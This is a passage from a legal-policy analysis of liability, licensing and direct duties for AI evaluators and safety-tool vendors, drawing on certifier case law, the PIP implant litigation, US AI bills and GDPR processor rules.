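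Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal of approval, then slipped on a vinyl floor and fell. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because the publisher had told readers it made sure advertised products were good. The court refused to make the publisher strictly liable, reasoning that an endorsement concerns a product's general design and that the publisher shouldn't have to pay because one pair was badly made. That limit would protect software certifiers less, since every copy of the same version has the same faults.

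Courts have disagreed even about the same certifier. William Snyder contracted HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984. The American Association of Blood Banks, which inspected and accredited blood banks, had not recommended a screening test that might have excluded the infected blood. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association owed patients a duty of care and upheld a verdict that found it 30% responsible. Three years later, a California appeals court held that the association owed no duty to a child also infected by a transfusion in 1984.

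Snyder's case is especially relevant to AI because the association's mistake was in the standard it set. An organisation that wrote the tests for a "safe medical chatbot" certificate might be liable on the same reasoning if they left out a known danger.

#### English law

The leading English case concerns the *Nicholas H*, a ship whose hull cracked while it was carrying cargo across the Atlantic in 1986. A surveyor from its classification society, an organisation that inspects ships and certifies that they are seaworthy, first called for permanent repairs, then accepted temporary ones and let the ship sail on. It sank about a week later. The cargo's owners lost roughly $6 million but recovered only $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was limited by law, so they sued the society for the rest.

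In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords ruled against the cargo owners by four votes to one. The majority held that it would not be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty of care on the classification society. Shipowners and cargo owners already divided their risks under international rules, and making the society liable would have disrupted that arrangement and added another layer of insurance. Lord Steyn also worried that classification societies would become defensive and refuse to survey the riskiest ships.

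The cargo owners' case concerned lost property. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. The clinic's patients are closer to that passenger than to the cargo owners, because they suffered physical injury and made no commercial bargain about the risk. They would still have to prove that the evaluator was careless.

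### The PIP breast implant litigation

Europe's largest test of a certifier's liability involved the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. PIP had hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, and TÜV Rheinland's approval allowed PIP to put the CE safety mark on its implants and sell them in the EU.

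TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. PIP went into liquidation, so many of them sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012 on medical advice. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Her lawyers argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that the company was using the wrong silicone. After two German courts rejected her claim, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what EU law required of TÜV Rheinland as the notified body.

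In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (February 2017), the EU court ruled that the medical devices directive then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that a notified body's work was meant to protect the people who use the devices. It left national law to decide whether those people could claim damages, as long as they were treated no worse than claimants in similar domestic cases and could enforce their claims in practice.

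Four months later the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim. According to Langenbucher's summary, the court reasoned that TÜV Rheinland could rely on the documents PIP gave it and had no duty to make unannounced visits or check the silicone itself.

The French cases took longer and reached the opposite result. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and ordered interim payments of €3,000 to each claimant. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. French law's broad principle that anyone whose fault harms someone else must compensate them gave the women a simpler route to compensation than German law did, but the main disagreement was about how much checking a careful notified body should have done.

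TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's implants under a single directive, yet a woman's chance of compensation depended largely on which country's courts heard her claim. Supporters of gatekeeper liability can fairly cite the case because PIP couldn't pay, it couldn't sell the implants without the certifier's approval, and a cheap check might have exposed the fraud. Opponents can reply that PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too, and that nobody knows how much fraud routine invoice checks would catch.

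EU rules have since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers, so a body that skipped them today would be easier to fault. German law has also changed slightly. In a health insurer's case over PIP implants, the Federal Court of Justice held in 2020 that people outside the contract between manufacturer and notified body can't sue on that contract but may have a claim in tort, depending on the facts.

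### Why the AI Act's insurance rule may not help injured people

Article 31(9) of the AI Act requires a notified body to take out "appropriate liability insurance" for its assessments, unless the member state takes on the liability or is itself responsible for the assessment. This requirement probably doesn't guarantee that a patient harmed by a carelessly approved system could collect from the notified body's insurer.

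Langenbucher notes that the Act doesn't specify whose claims the insurance has to cover. The requirement could cover claims by injured people, or only claims by the AI provider that hired the notified body, for example because a faulty assessment forced the provider to withdraw a product. Langenbucher thinks the narrower reading is more likely, because the Act leaves injured people's claims to the Product Liability Directive, which doesn't cover evaluators.

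Even on the wider reading, liability insurance pays only what the insured party legally owes. If a German court held, as in Schmitt's case, that the notified body had done all that the law required, the insurer would owe the patient nothing. If a French court found fault, the insurer might have to pay, but the Act sets no minimum amount of cover, and a policy limited to €1 million would cover only a tenth of the €10 million in the clinic's case. The Act also gives injured people no right to claim directly from the insurer, although EU law gives that right to victims of road accidents.

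An insurance policy may also exclude people in other countries. PIP's insurer, Allianz, covered only women who had their operations in France. A woman who received her implants in Germany argued that this was discrimination based on nationality, but in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's general ban on such discrimination did not apply to the policy.

Based on the German ruling of 2020, people harmed by AI systems might be able to sue a notified body in tort for breaking the AI Act's rules on notified bodies, if German courts decide that those rules exist partly to protect them. The notified body's insurance could then pay the damages, provided that the policy covered such claims. The Act doesn't require other evaluators, including most firms that test chatbots, to carry insurance.

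## The case for licensing evaluators instead of suing them

A lawsuit against a certifier begins only after someone has been hurt, and the PIP litigation shows how much the outcome can vary by country. A licensing authority can check an evaluator's skills and independence before the evaluator tests anything, and can bar it from testing if it does poor work. Supporters of licensing think this suits AI better than lawsuits do, at least while experts disagree about what counts as a proper test.

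### Why lawsuits may suit AI evaluators badly

Langenbucher contrasts "fairness", whose meaning is unsettled, with terms such as "going concern" (a business that can keep operating), which the financial auditing profession defined long ago.

The problem remains even where a law prescribes the measurement. Under New York City's hiring law, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Langenbucher notes that this measure catches some kinds of discrimination and misses others. An auditor could calculate it perfectly and still pass a tool that rejects older applicants, because the audit covers only sex and race. A court would then have to decide, with little established practice to guide it, whether a competent auditor should have gone beyond the city's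 rules.

Evaluators also see only part of what they test. With "black-box" access, they can only send questions to a system and read its answers. With "white-box" access, they can also examine its internal parameters, training data and development, which is closer to what a financial auditor gets. Some researchers cited by Langenbucher argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit of the most advanced models. An evaluator that could only send the clinic's chatbot sample questions would have a fair excuse for missing a flaw in the filter's code.

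The public may not know how narrow a test was. A patient who sees "certified" on a chatbot's home page may assume the certificate covers dosing, even if the evaluator checked only for bias. The threat of damages also does little to deter a new testing firm with few assets and no reputation to lose.

These arguments, too, are weaker against negligence liability, because a firm that botches the one test it promised has little excuse. Unsettled standards are also a problem for a licensing authority, which has to decide who is competent. But the authority can revise its requirements for every evaluator at once, whereas a court settles one dispute, often years after the test.

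### Langenbucher's alternative

Langenbucher would replace strict liability with three sets of rules. The first would require evaluators to publish their general testing methods and standards, and to issue a short certificate or score for each client. The clinic's evaluator might disclose that it sends every medical chatbot 5,000 dosing questions and fails any that gives more than five dangerous answers. (The numbers are invented.) It would publish the clinic's result but not the clinic's transcripts or settings. Patients could then see what the certificate covered, and rival evaluators could criticise the method.

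Evaluators would lose some of the commercial value of the methods they had developed, and early publication might lock in poor methods as the standard. Langenbucher accepts both drawbacks because otherwise nobody could detect when a certificate had failed.

The second set concerns accreditation and independence, modelled on the EU's notified bodies. Under the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, that company's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its staff may not help design or market high-risk AI, and it may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. New York City's law requires independence but not a licence. Consultancies that help companies assess themselves under the AI Act do not have to be independent or licensed.

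Langenbucher reports that in a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, people who work on AI audits supported compulsory audits and publishing the main results but showed little enthusiasm for accrediting auditors. Official status also doesn't guarantee thorough checking, since TÜV Rheinland was a notified body when it approved PIP's implants.

Third, a committee at the client would deal with the evaluator. Large companies already have audit committees, ideally made up of independent directors, so that an auditor can report a problem to someone other than the managers who caused it. An AI committee would also have to help lawyers, managers and programmers understand one another. At some companies an existing committee oversees AI, as Citigroup's technology committee does. In a study of company disclosures that Langenbucher cites, the share of companies that made at least one board committee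 responsible for AI rose from 11% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. But directors who are both independent and knowledgeable about AI are hard to find, and a small clinic may have no independent directors at all.

None of the three would compensate a patient. Langenbucher's scheme therefore relies on injured people being able to recover damages from someone else, such as the product's manufacturer.

### Private regulators and verification organisations

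Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger role for private firms in what they call regulatory markets. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcome. A notified body, by contrast, mostly checks products against rules and standards that others wrote.

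Companies that choose their own regulator have an incentive to pick the most lenient one, so the design depends on the government measuring outcomes well. That is feasible for common accidents but much harder for rare disasters.

Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a similar idea under the name "independent verification organisations". California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, combined it with a safe harbour. The state would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers, and developers who volunteered for certification would have gained some protection in return against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, also uses licensed verifiers but makes them compulsory for the largest developers.

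Another proposal addresses the public's misreading of certificates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four "AI assurance levels" for audits of the most advanced developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest involves continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Putting the level on a certificate would tell readers how much confidence the certificate deserved. A court or licensing authority could also compare the auditor's work with the level it had claimed.

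*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) calls on AI companies to promise that they won't sue outside testers whom no company has hired, or suspend their accounts, for testing systems in good faith. Without that promise, companies' terms of use can deter such tests. The promise would protect testers only from the company, so it wouldn't weaken injured people's claims for compensation. The tests could also expose faults that a paid evaluator had overlooked.

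### What lawmakers have chosen

The American texts below all deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. None would license or supervise the clinic's evaluator.

| Text | Who may audit | Who hires and pays | What a careless auditor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party with proven competence | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | No licence to lose; the fines appear to be aimed at developers |
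| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | An independent third party with proven competence | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | No licence to lose; the fines for this part apply only to developers |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department | The developer, under federal conflict-of-interest rules | Loss of its licence |
| Anthropic's draft | An evaluator that registers and certifies itself | The developer may pay; the fee can't depend on the result | No licence to lose; state liability law remains |

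#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers compliance with the act and the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards barely exist yet for frontier AI, so the requirement may give courts and auditors little guidance.

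Under the Illinois act, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must give the auditor the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The software distributor Carahsoft adds in its summary that the developer must publish an overview and a redacted report within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, which gives injured people no right to sue. An auditor that did poor work would mainly risk losing clients, and a client that wanted an easy audit might not object.

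#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create two kinds of check. One is a yearly audit of developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The audit would establish whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

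Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A senior official of the verifier would have to certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material. The verifier would remain responsible for all of the work, including any part it subcontracted.

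To get a licence, an organisation would submit its testing methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favours this approach because it avoids writing technical standards into law, where they would soon go out of date. The government would have to revoke the licence if the organisation departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods.

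The government would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This resembles strict liability because the government wouldn't need to prove carelessness, but the verifier would lose its business instead of paying the victims.

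The effects of such a rule would depend heavily on how officials applied it. In the invented example of evaluators, careful testing missed a fault in 1% of products and careless testing missed one in 7%. If each evaluator had 100 clients a year and lost its licence after a single missed fault, a careful one would have a 63% chance of losing it within a year. If officials revoked licences only after four missed faults, the chance would be about 2% for the careful evaluator and 93% for the careless one.

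A licensing authority that can see all of an evaluator's results can learn more than a court hearing one patient's case. But this works only if faults are discovered and evaluators have many clients. Few developers are large enough to need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act, and officials could not wait for four catastrophes before judging a verifier, so they would have to rely mostly on its methods and reports.

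LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources saw a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

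#### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models, and they would have to report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

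According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft bill would let evaluators certify their own competence, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. The draft has no equivalent of the licence that Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets depend on. To block a model, the government would have to make its own case to a federal court, which would not defer to the evaluator's findings.

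Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, noted that the evaluator a developer picks may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who responded that the draft bill preserves states' common law on liability, including negligence, and that Anthropic would clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. The draft as published would have overridden state laws on third-party evaluation, including Illinois's.

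### The objection that a safe harbour removes both checks

Suppose a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, and almost anyone can issue one. Injured people can't sue the developer, and no authority checks that the evaluator did its job. They can't sue the evaluator either, unless a court finds that it owed them a duty of care.

A safe harbour can also change which evaluator a developer wants. In the earlier figures, a careful test cost €50,000 more than a careless one and prevented €600,000 of expected harm, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm would gain €550,000 by choosing it. If either certificate gave full immunity, the developer would save €50,000 by choosing the careless test. Immunity is also worth most to developers with the most dangerous products, so it could attract the clients that evaluators ought to turn away.

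Supporters of safe harbours reply that developers need a reason to submit to testing when the law doesn't require it. The protection could also be weaker than immunity. A certificate could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which injured people could rebut with evidence. The protection could cover only the risks the evaluator tested, so a certificate for bias would not protect the developer against a claim over a wrong dose. A developer that hid information from the evaluator could lose all protection.

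These limits would help, but under a presumption the patients would still need evidence that the companies mostly hold. Strict licensing matters more, because the developer would then have no careless evaluator to choose. A law that requires audits, like the one in Illinois, doesn't need to offer legal protection as a reward for them.

The objection is only partly right about Anthropic's draft. The draft has weak controls on evaluators but, according to Cimino, leaves liability law in place. An injured person could still try to sue the developer or the evaluator for negligence, though that would be difficult.

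Licensing can be combined with lawsuits. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU required credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay, to register with a regulator and disclose their methods. In 2013 it also made them liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct. A similar rule for AI evaluators would let patients sue over the worst failures and spare careful firms from paying for every fault they missed. It would not by itself end evaluators' dependence on their clients. Langenbucher notes that the companies whose debt the agencies rate still pay for the ratings.

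## The case for giving vendors direct duties, as privacy law does for data processors

Licensing would put the clinic's evaluator under a regulator's control, but not the company that sold the clinic its filter. Since 2018, European privacy law has left the organisation that chose such a supplier in charge, but has also given the supplier a shorter list of duties of its own. Regulators and injured people can enforce these duties regardless of the contract between the two companies. Supporters of direct duties want AI law to treat vendors the same way.

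### How the GDPR binds a supplier

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the clinic is the controller of its patients' messages because it decides why and how to use them. If the filter runs on the vendor's servers and reads those messages for the clinic, the vendor is a processor. The GDPR therefore already applies to the vendor, but it covers only how the vendor handles the data.

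Article 28, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, allows the clinic to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of protecting the data. The two companies must have a written contract, and the article dictates much of what goes into it. Among other things, the vendor must agree to:

- handle the data only on the clinic's documented instructions
- take the security measures that the GDPR requires
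- help the clinic respond to patients' requests and deal with data breaches
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- give the clinic the information it needs to show compliance, and allow audits

The vendor must also tell the clinic immediately if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. It can't bring in a subcontractor (a "sub-processor") without the clinic's written permission. If the clinic has given general permission, the vendor must announce each change of subcontractor so that the clinic can object. The subcontractor must accept the same data protection duties, and the vendor stays fully liable to the clinic for the subcontractor's failures.

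Most of these duties apply through the contract, but Article 32 binds the processor directly, however favourable its contract is. It requires both controller and processor to keep data secure to a level that matches the risk, and to test their security measures regularly where appropriate.

A processor that starts making the controller's decisions takes on the controller's heavier duties. For example, if the vendor used patients' messages to train filters for other customers without the clinic's instructions, it would count as a controller for that use. The AI Act has a similar rule for deployers that change a system's purpose.

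#### Compensation and fines

Article 82 of the GDPR lets anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation claim compensation, including for non-financial harm such as distress. The clinic is liable for damage caused by any unlawful processing it is involved in. The vendor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the clinic's lawful instructions. To escape liability, either company must prove that it was "not in any way responsible".

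If the clinic and the vendor are both responsible, a patient can collect the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share, as under the Product Liability Directive. If the vendor left a database open, the clinic might still bear part of the loss because it had sent patients' names that the filter didn't need. The UK's version of the GDPR keeps the same rules in its chapter *Remedies, liability and penalties*.

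Regulators can also fine either company. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, the maximum fine for breaching the rules on processors and security is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles.

#### The controller still answers for the processor

A customer can still be liable when its supplier has direct duties. Clifford Chance's *CJEU decisions on administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) describes a Lithuanian public health agency's challenge to a fine over an app that a contractor had developed. In that case, *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (C-683/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation that helped decide what an app would do with personal data can be the data controller even if it never handled the data, agreed to the app's release or acquired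 the app. It avoids this only if it expressly objected before the release.

The court added that regulators can fine a controller for its processor's operations, provided the controller's own breach was intentional or negligent. The controller isn't liable for those operations if the processor used the data for its own purposes, departed from the arrangements the controller had set, or acted in a way the controller couldn't reasonably be thought to have consented to.

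Long supply chains make that responsibility harder to carry out. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed them in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024). A controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor, however low the risk. It must check that each offers sufficient guarantees, though it can start from what its own processor tells it and look harder where the risk is high. It doesn't have to read every subcontract, but it still makes the final decision to use each sub-processor and is responsible for that decision. If the clinic's vendor ran its filter on another company's model in a third company's data centre, the clinic would need to know about both companies.

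#### The 2026 reform

The EU is revising the GDPR, and the Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position would keep the current definition of personal data, clarify the rules on pseudonymised data and change how companies report incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). These changes would leave the basic division between controller and processor in place.

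The wording on pseudonymised data could still matter to filter vendors. If the clinic replaced patients' names with codes before sending messages to the filter, the vendor might argue that it couldn't identify anyone, held no personal data and so wasn't a processor. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the reform must first go through negotiations with the European Parliament. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, notes that existing rules remain fully in force until the institutions agree a final text.

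### What enforcement against processors looks like

Advanced Computer Software Group supplied patient-record and care-planning software to the National Health Service and other care providers. In August 2022 attackers used a valid username and password to log in to one of its systems, which didn't ask for a second proof of identity. They then probably exploited a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for two years earlier. According to the UK Information Commissioner's Office's *Penalty Notice* (2025), the attackers took the data of 79,404 people, including instructions for getting into the homes of 890 of them. About 658 customers lost access to software, in some cases for more than nine months.

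The ICO fined Advanced £3,076,320 in March 2025, solely for its role as a processor. It had proposed £6.09 million, and the final sum included a 20% discount for settling. According to Clifford Chance's *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption* (2025), this was the ICO's first fine against a processor under the GDPR. Before the GDPR the ICO could fine only controllers, as Pinsent Masons' *NHS processor fined £3m after ransomware data breach* notes, so it could have fined Advanced's customers but not Advanced itself.

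The ICO rejected two arguments that AI vendors are likely to make. Advanced said it had expected customers to resist the extra login step, but the ICO replied that this didn't excuse failing to install such a basic protection, or even to recommend it. Advanced's standard contract also required customers to protect their own data, but the ICO held that this didn't reduce Advanced's responsibility. By the same reasoning, a filter vendor that knew its customers used unsafe settings and never warned them could not simply blame the customers.

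The case is less encouraging about prevention. Advanced's failings dated back to May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, yet the ICO began investigating only after news reports of the attack. A processor must report a breach to its customers but not to the regulator. The fine came to about £39 for each person whose data was stolen, and none of it went to them. It was also much smaller than the £21 million or more that Advanced spent on recovery. However, the ICO could fine Advanced even though it had no evidence that anyone had been harmed, whereas a negligence claim would have required an injured claimant.

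European regulators have fined other vendors directly. France's regulator fined Dedalus Biologie, which supplies software to medical laboratories, €1.5 million in 2022 after medical data on nearly 500,000 people appeared online. In October 2025 the ICO fined Capita Pension Solutions £6 million for its failings as a processor for pension schemes, after a cyberattack.

#### Business associates in American health care

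American health privacy law is a useful comparison because it changed how it treats suppliers. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) calls a company that handles patient information for a hospital or insurer a "business associate". At first, business associates had duties only under their contracts with the hospital or insurer. The HITECH Act of 2009 made them directly liable to the government for many violations, and a 2013 rule put this into effect and extended it to their subcontractors.

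The US Department of Health and Human Services reached its first settlement with a business associate in 2016. Catholic Health Care Services, which provided management services to nursing homes, paid $650,000 after the theft of an unprotected phone holding data on 412 residents. In 2020 CHSPSC, which served a large hospital chain, paid $2.3 million, or less than 40 cents a person, after hackers took the data of more than six million people. Later settlements have mostly been smaller, such as $350,000 from the software company MedEvolve in 2023 and $175,000 from the accounting firm BST & Co. in 2025.

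These figures show that a regulator can enforce direct duties against suppliers, including quite small ones. They don't show that suppliers became more careful, because nobody can observe the breaches that the 2013 rule prevented. HIPAA also gives patients no right to sue, so anyone seeking compensation has to rely on other law, usually state law.

### Financial regulators' powers over vendors

Privacy law mostly concerns what a supplier does with data. Financial regulators also check whether the supplier's service works, which is closer to the kind of oversight a safety filter needs.

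The US Bank Service Company Act of 1962 covers outside firms that perform certain services for banks, such as processing payments. Federal regulators can examine and regulate that work as if the bank were doing it. They share their reports with the vendor's client banks but don't publish them, so a small bank can learn things about a dominant supplier that it couldn't find out alone. The services the act lists are largely clerical and accounting work and "similar functions", and it isn't clear that a chatbot's safety filter would qualify.

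Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers remain responsible for the technology they buy, but the EU's financial supervisors also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An overseer can demand documents, inspect a supplier's premises and recommend changes. A supplier that obstructs it can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The supplier may decline a recommendation if it explains why, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service.

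The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate certain suppliers to financial firms as "critical third parties". Under rules in force since January 2025, those suppliers must manage risks to their services, test their ability to cope with disruption, and report serious incidents to regulators and customers. Regulators can publicly censure a supplier or bar it from serving financial firms, though they can't fine it.

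DORA and the UK regime are meant for companies whose failure could disrupt the whole financial system. Similar rules might suit a model provider that thousands of hospitals depend on. But regulators would not designate the clinic's filter vendor under such rules, because it is so small that its failure would harm only its own customers' patients.

### What direct duties would require in the clinic's case

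The GDPR does not make the vendor liable for a missed dose, because a filter that lets dangerous advice through has probably still kept the patients' data secure. Lawmakers would have to write new safety duties and apply the GDPR's system of fines and compensation to them.

The certification body, which the GDPR treats separately from the processor, is a better model for the evaluator. Under Articles 42 and 43, it must be accredited, independent and free of conflicts of interest. It is responsible for assessing clients properly and must withdraw a certificate when the client no longer meets the requirements. Certificates last at most three years and don't reduce the client's own responsibility. Regulators can fine a certification body up to the same €10 million or 2% of turnover.

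The table is an outline of how both sets of rules might carry over to AI.

| Subject | Filter vendor | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work | Test the filter on dangerous doses before release and after each update | Use competent staff and approved test criteria |
| Limits of the service | Give the clinic a written list of what the filter should block and its known gaps | State on the certificate what it tested, and when the certificate expires |
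| Problems | Tell every customer promptly about a dangerous miss found at any of them | Withdraw the certificate and tell the regulator why |
| The client's mistakes | Warn the clinic if its settings are unsafe | Refuse a certificate if the clinic withholds necessary access |
| Subcontractors | Name them and bind them to the same duties | Remain responsible for tests it passes on |
| Compensation | Pay for harm caused by breaking these duties, unless it proves it wasn't responsible | None under the GDPR's model; lawmakers would have to add it |

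A law giving vendors direct duties would help some people whom product liability leaves out. The EU's product liability rules don't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, but Article 82 of the GDPR covers both "material or non-material damage". If the vendor of a bias-correction tool had a direct duty to test it, a rejected job applicant could claim from the vendor under a rule like Article 82. The applicant would still have to show that the vendor broke the duty and that the breach caused a loss.

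Regulators could also act before anyone was hurt. In the earlier example, €30,000 of extra testing a year cut the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. If the vendor faced only a fine after a failure, the fine would have to exceed €3 million to make the testing worthwhile, even if every failure led to one. If only one failure in five did, it would have to exceed €15 million, which is above the GDPR's €10 million limit for a company of this size. If a regulator instead inspected one vendor in 20 each year and fined any that hadn't done the testing, a fine of just over €600,000 would be enough. The vendor would have to be able to pay it, and the regulator would have to carry out the inspections. The ICO's record with Advanced gives some reason to doubt that a regulator would.

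### Vendors design the behaviour that processors only carry out

A processor can have lighter duties because somebody else makes the important decisions. A payroll company calculates wages as its client instructs. The clinic, by contrast, bought its filter because it didn't know how to recognise every dangerous dose. The clinic chose a strictness setting, but the vendor decided what the filter would treat as dangerous, what data to train it on and when to update it.

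If AI law copied Article 82 without adding safety duties, the vendor could argue that it had followed the clinic's instructions and owed the patients nothing more. If AI law copied the rule that a processor that makes the controller's decisions becomes a controller, nearly every safety-tool vendor would immediately lose the processor's lighter role and be in a position close to a manufacturer's under product liability.

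Supporters can reply that data processors also make some decisions themselves. European regulators' guidance lets a processor choose technical details such as which software to use. Advanced left out the second login step on some of its products without being told to, and the ICO held it responsible for how it had designed its own security. The vendor could likewise be responsible for designing and testing the filter, and the clinic for the filter's settings and for deciding to let a chatbot answer patients.

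Direct duties work best where regulators can compare the vendor with an accepted standard. The ICO could point to national guidance recommending a vulnerability scan at least once a month, and to a certification scheme that required companies to install critical updates within 14 days. No comparable standard sets how many dangerous answers a competent dosing filter may miss. For now, regulators could more easily enforce duties to test, keep records, disclose known gaps and report failures than a duty to meet a particular accuracy level.

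The processor model fits some safety services better than it fits software. If a firm's staff read a sample of the chatbot's conversations each day, looking for problems the clinic has listed, the firm is acting on the clinic's instructions. The EU's product liability rules probably don't cover such a firm, so direct duties would fill a gap.

The processor model fits evaluators worst. A processor must follow its client's documented instructions and help the client show its own compliance. An evaluator working on those terms could run only the tests its client allowed. Privacy regulators already recognise this problem in other professions. The ICO's guidance, for example, treats an accountant bound by professional rules as a controller, because the client can't order the accountant to ignore those rules.

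The GDPR's certification rules avoid the problem by requiring independence, but they give injured people less recourse. Article 82 allows claims only against controllers and processors. Someone who relied on a carelessly issued privacy certificate could complain to a regulator, which might fine the certifier or end its accreditation. That person would need national law to claim compensation from the certifier.

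## Whether contracts move the cost to the supplier at fault

Making the deployer pay for all the harm works best if its contracts pass the cost on to the supplier that caused it. The hypothetical clinic's contract caps the filter vendor's liability at one year's fees, so the clinic recovers only €120,000 (1.2%) of the €10 million it pays its patients. The cap doesn't bind the patients, but it determines which company bears the loss if they sue the clinic.

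A low cap also gives the vendor little reason to prevent the loss. In the earlier example, once the clinic has hired a pharmacist, €30,000 of extra testing by the vendor cuts the yearly chance of a €10 million loss from 1% to 0.5%. The table assumes that the filter is wholly to blame and that the clinic recovers as much as the cap allows.

| Cap on the vendor's liability | Clinic recovers | Share of the loss | Yearly saving to the vendor from testing |
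|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' fees | €60,000 | 0.6% | €300 |
| One year's fees | €120,000 | 1.2% | €600 |
| Five years' fees | €600,000 | 6% | €3,000 |
| 50 years' fees | €6 million | 60% | €30,000 |
| No cap | €10 million | 100% | €50,000 |

The testing pays for itself only if the cap is above 50 years' fees.

### What standard terms contain

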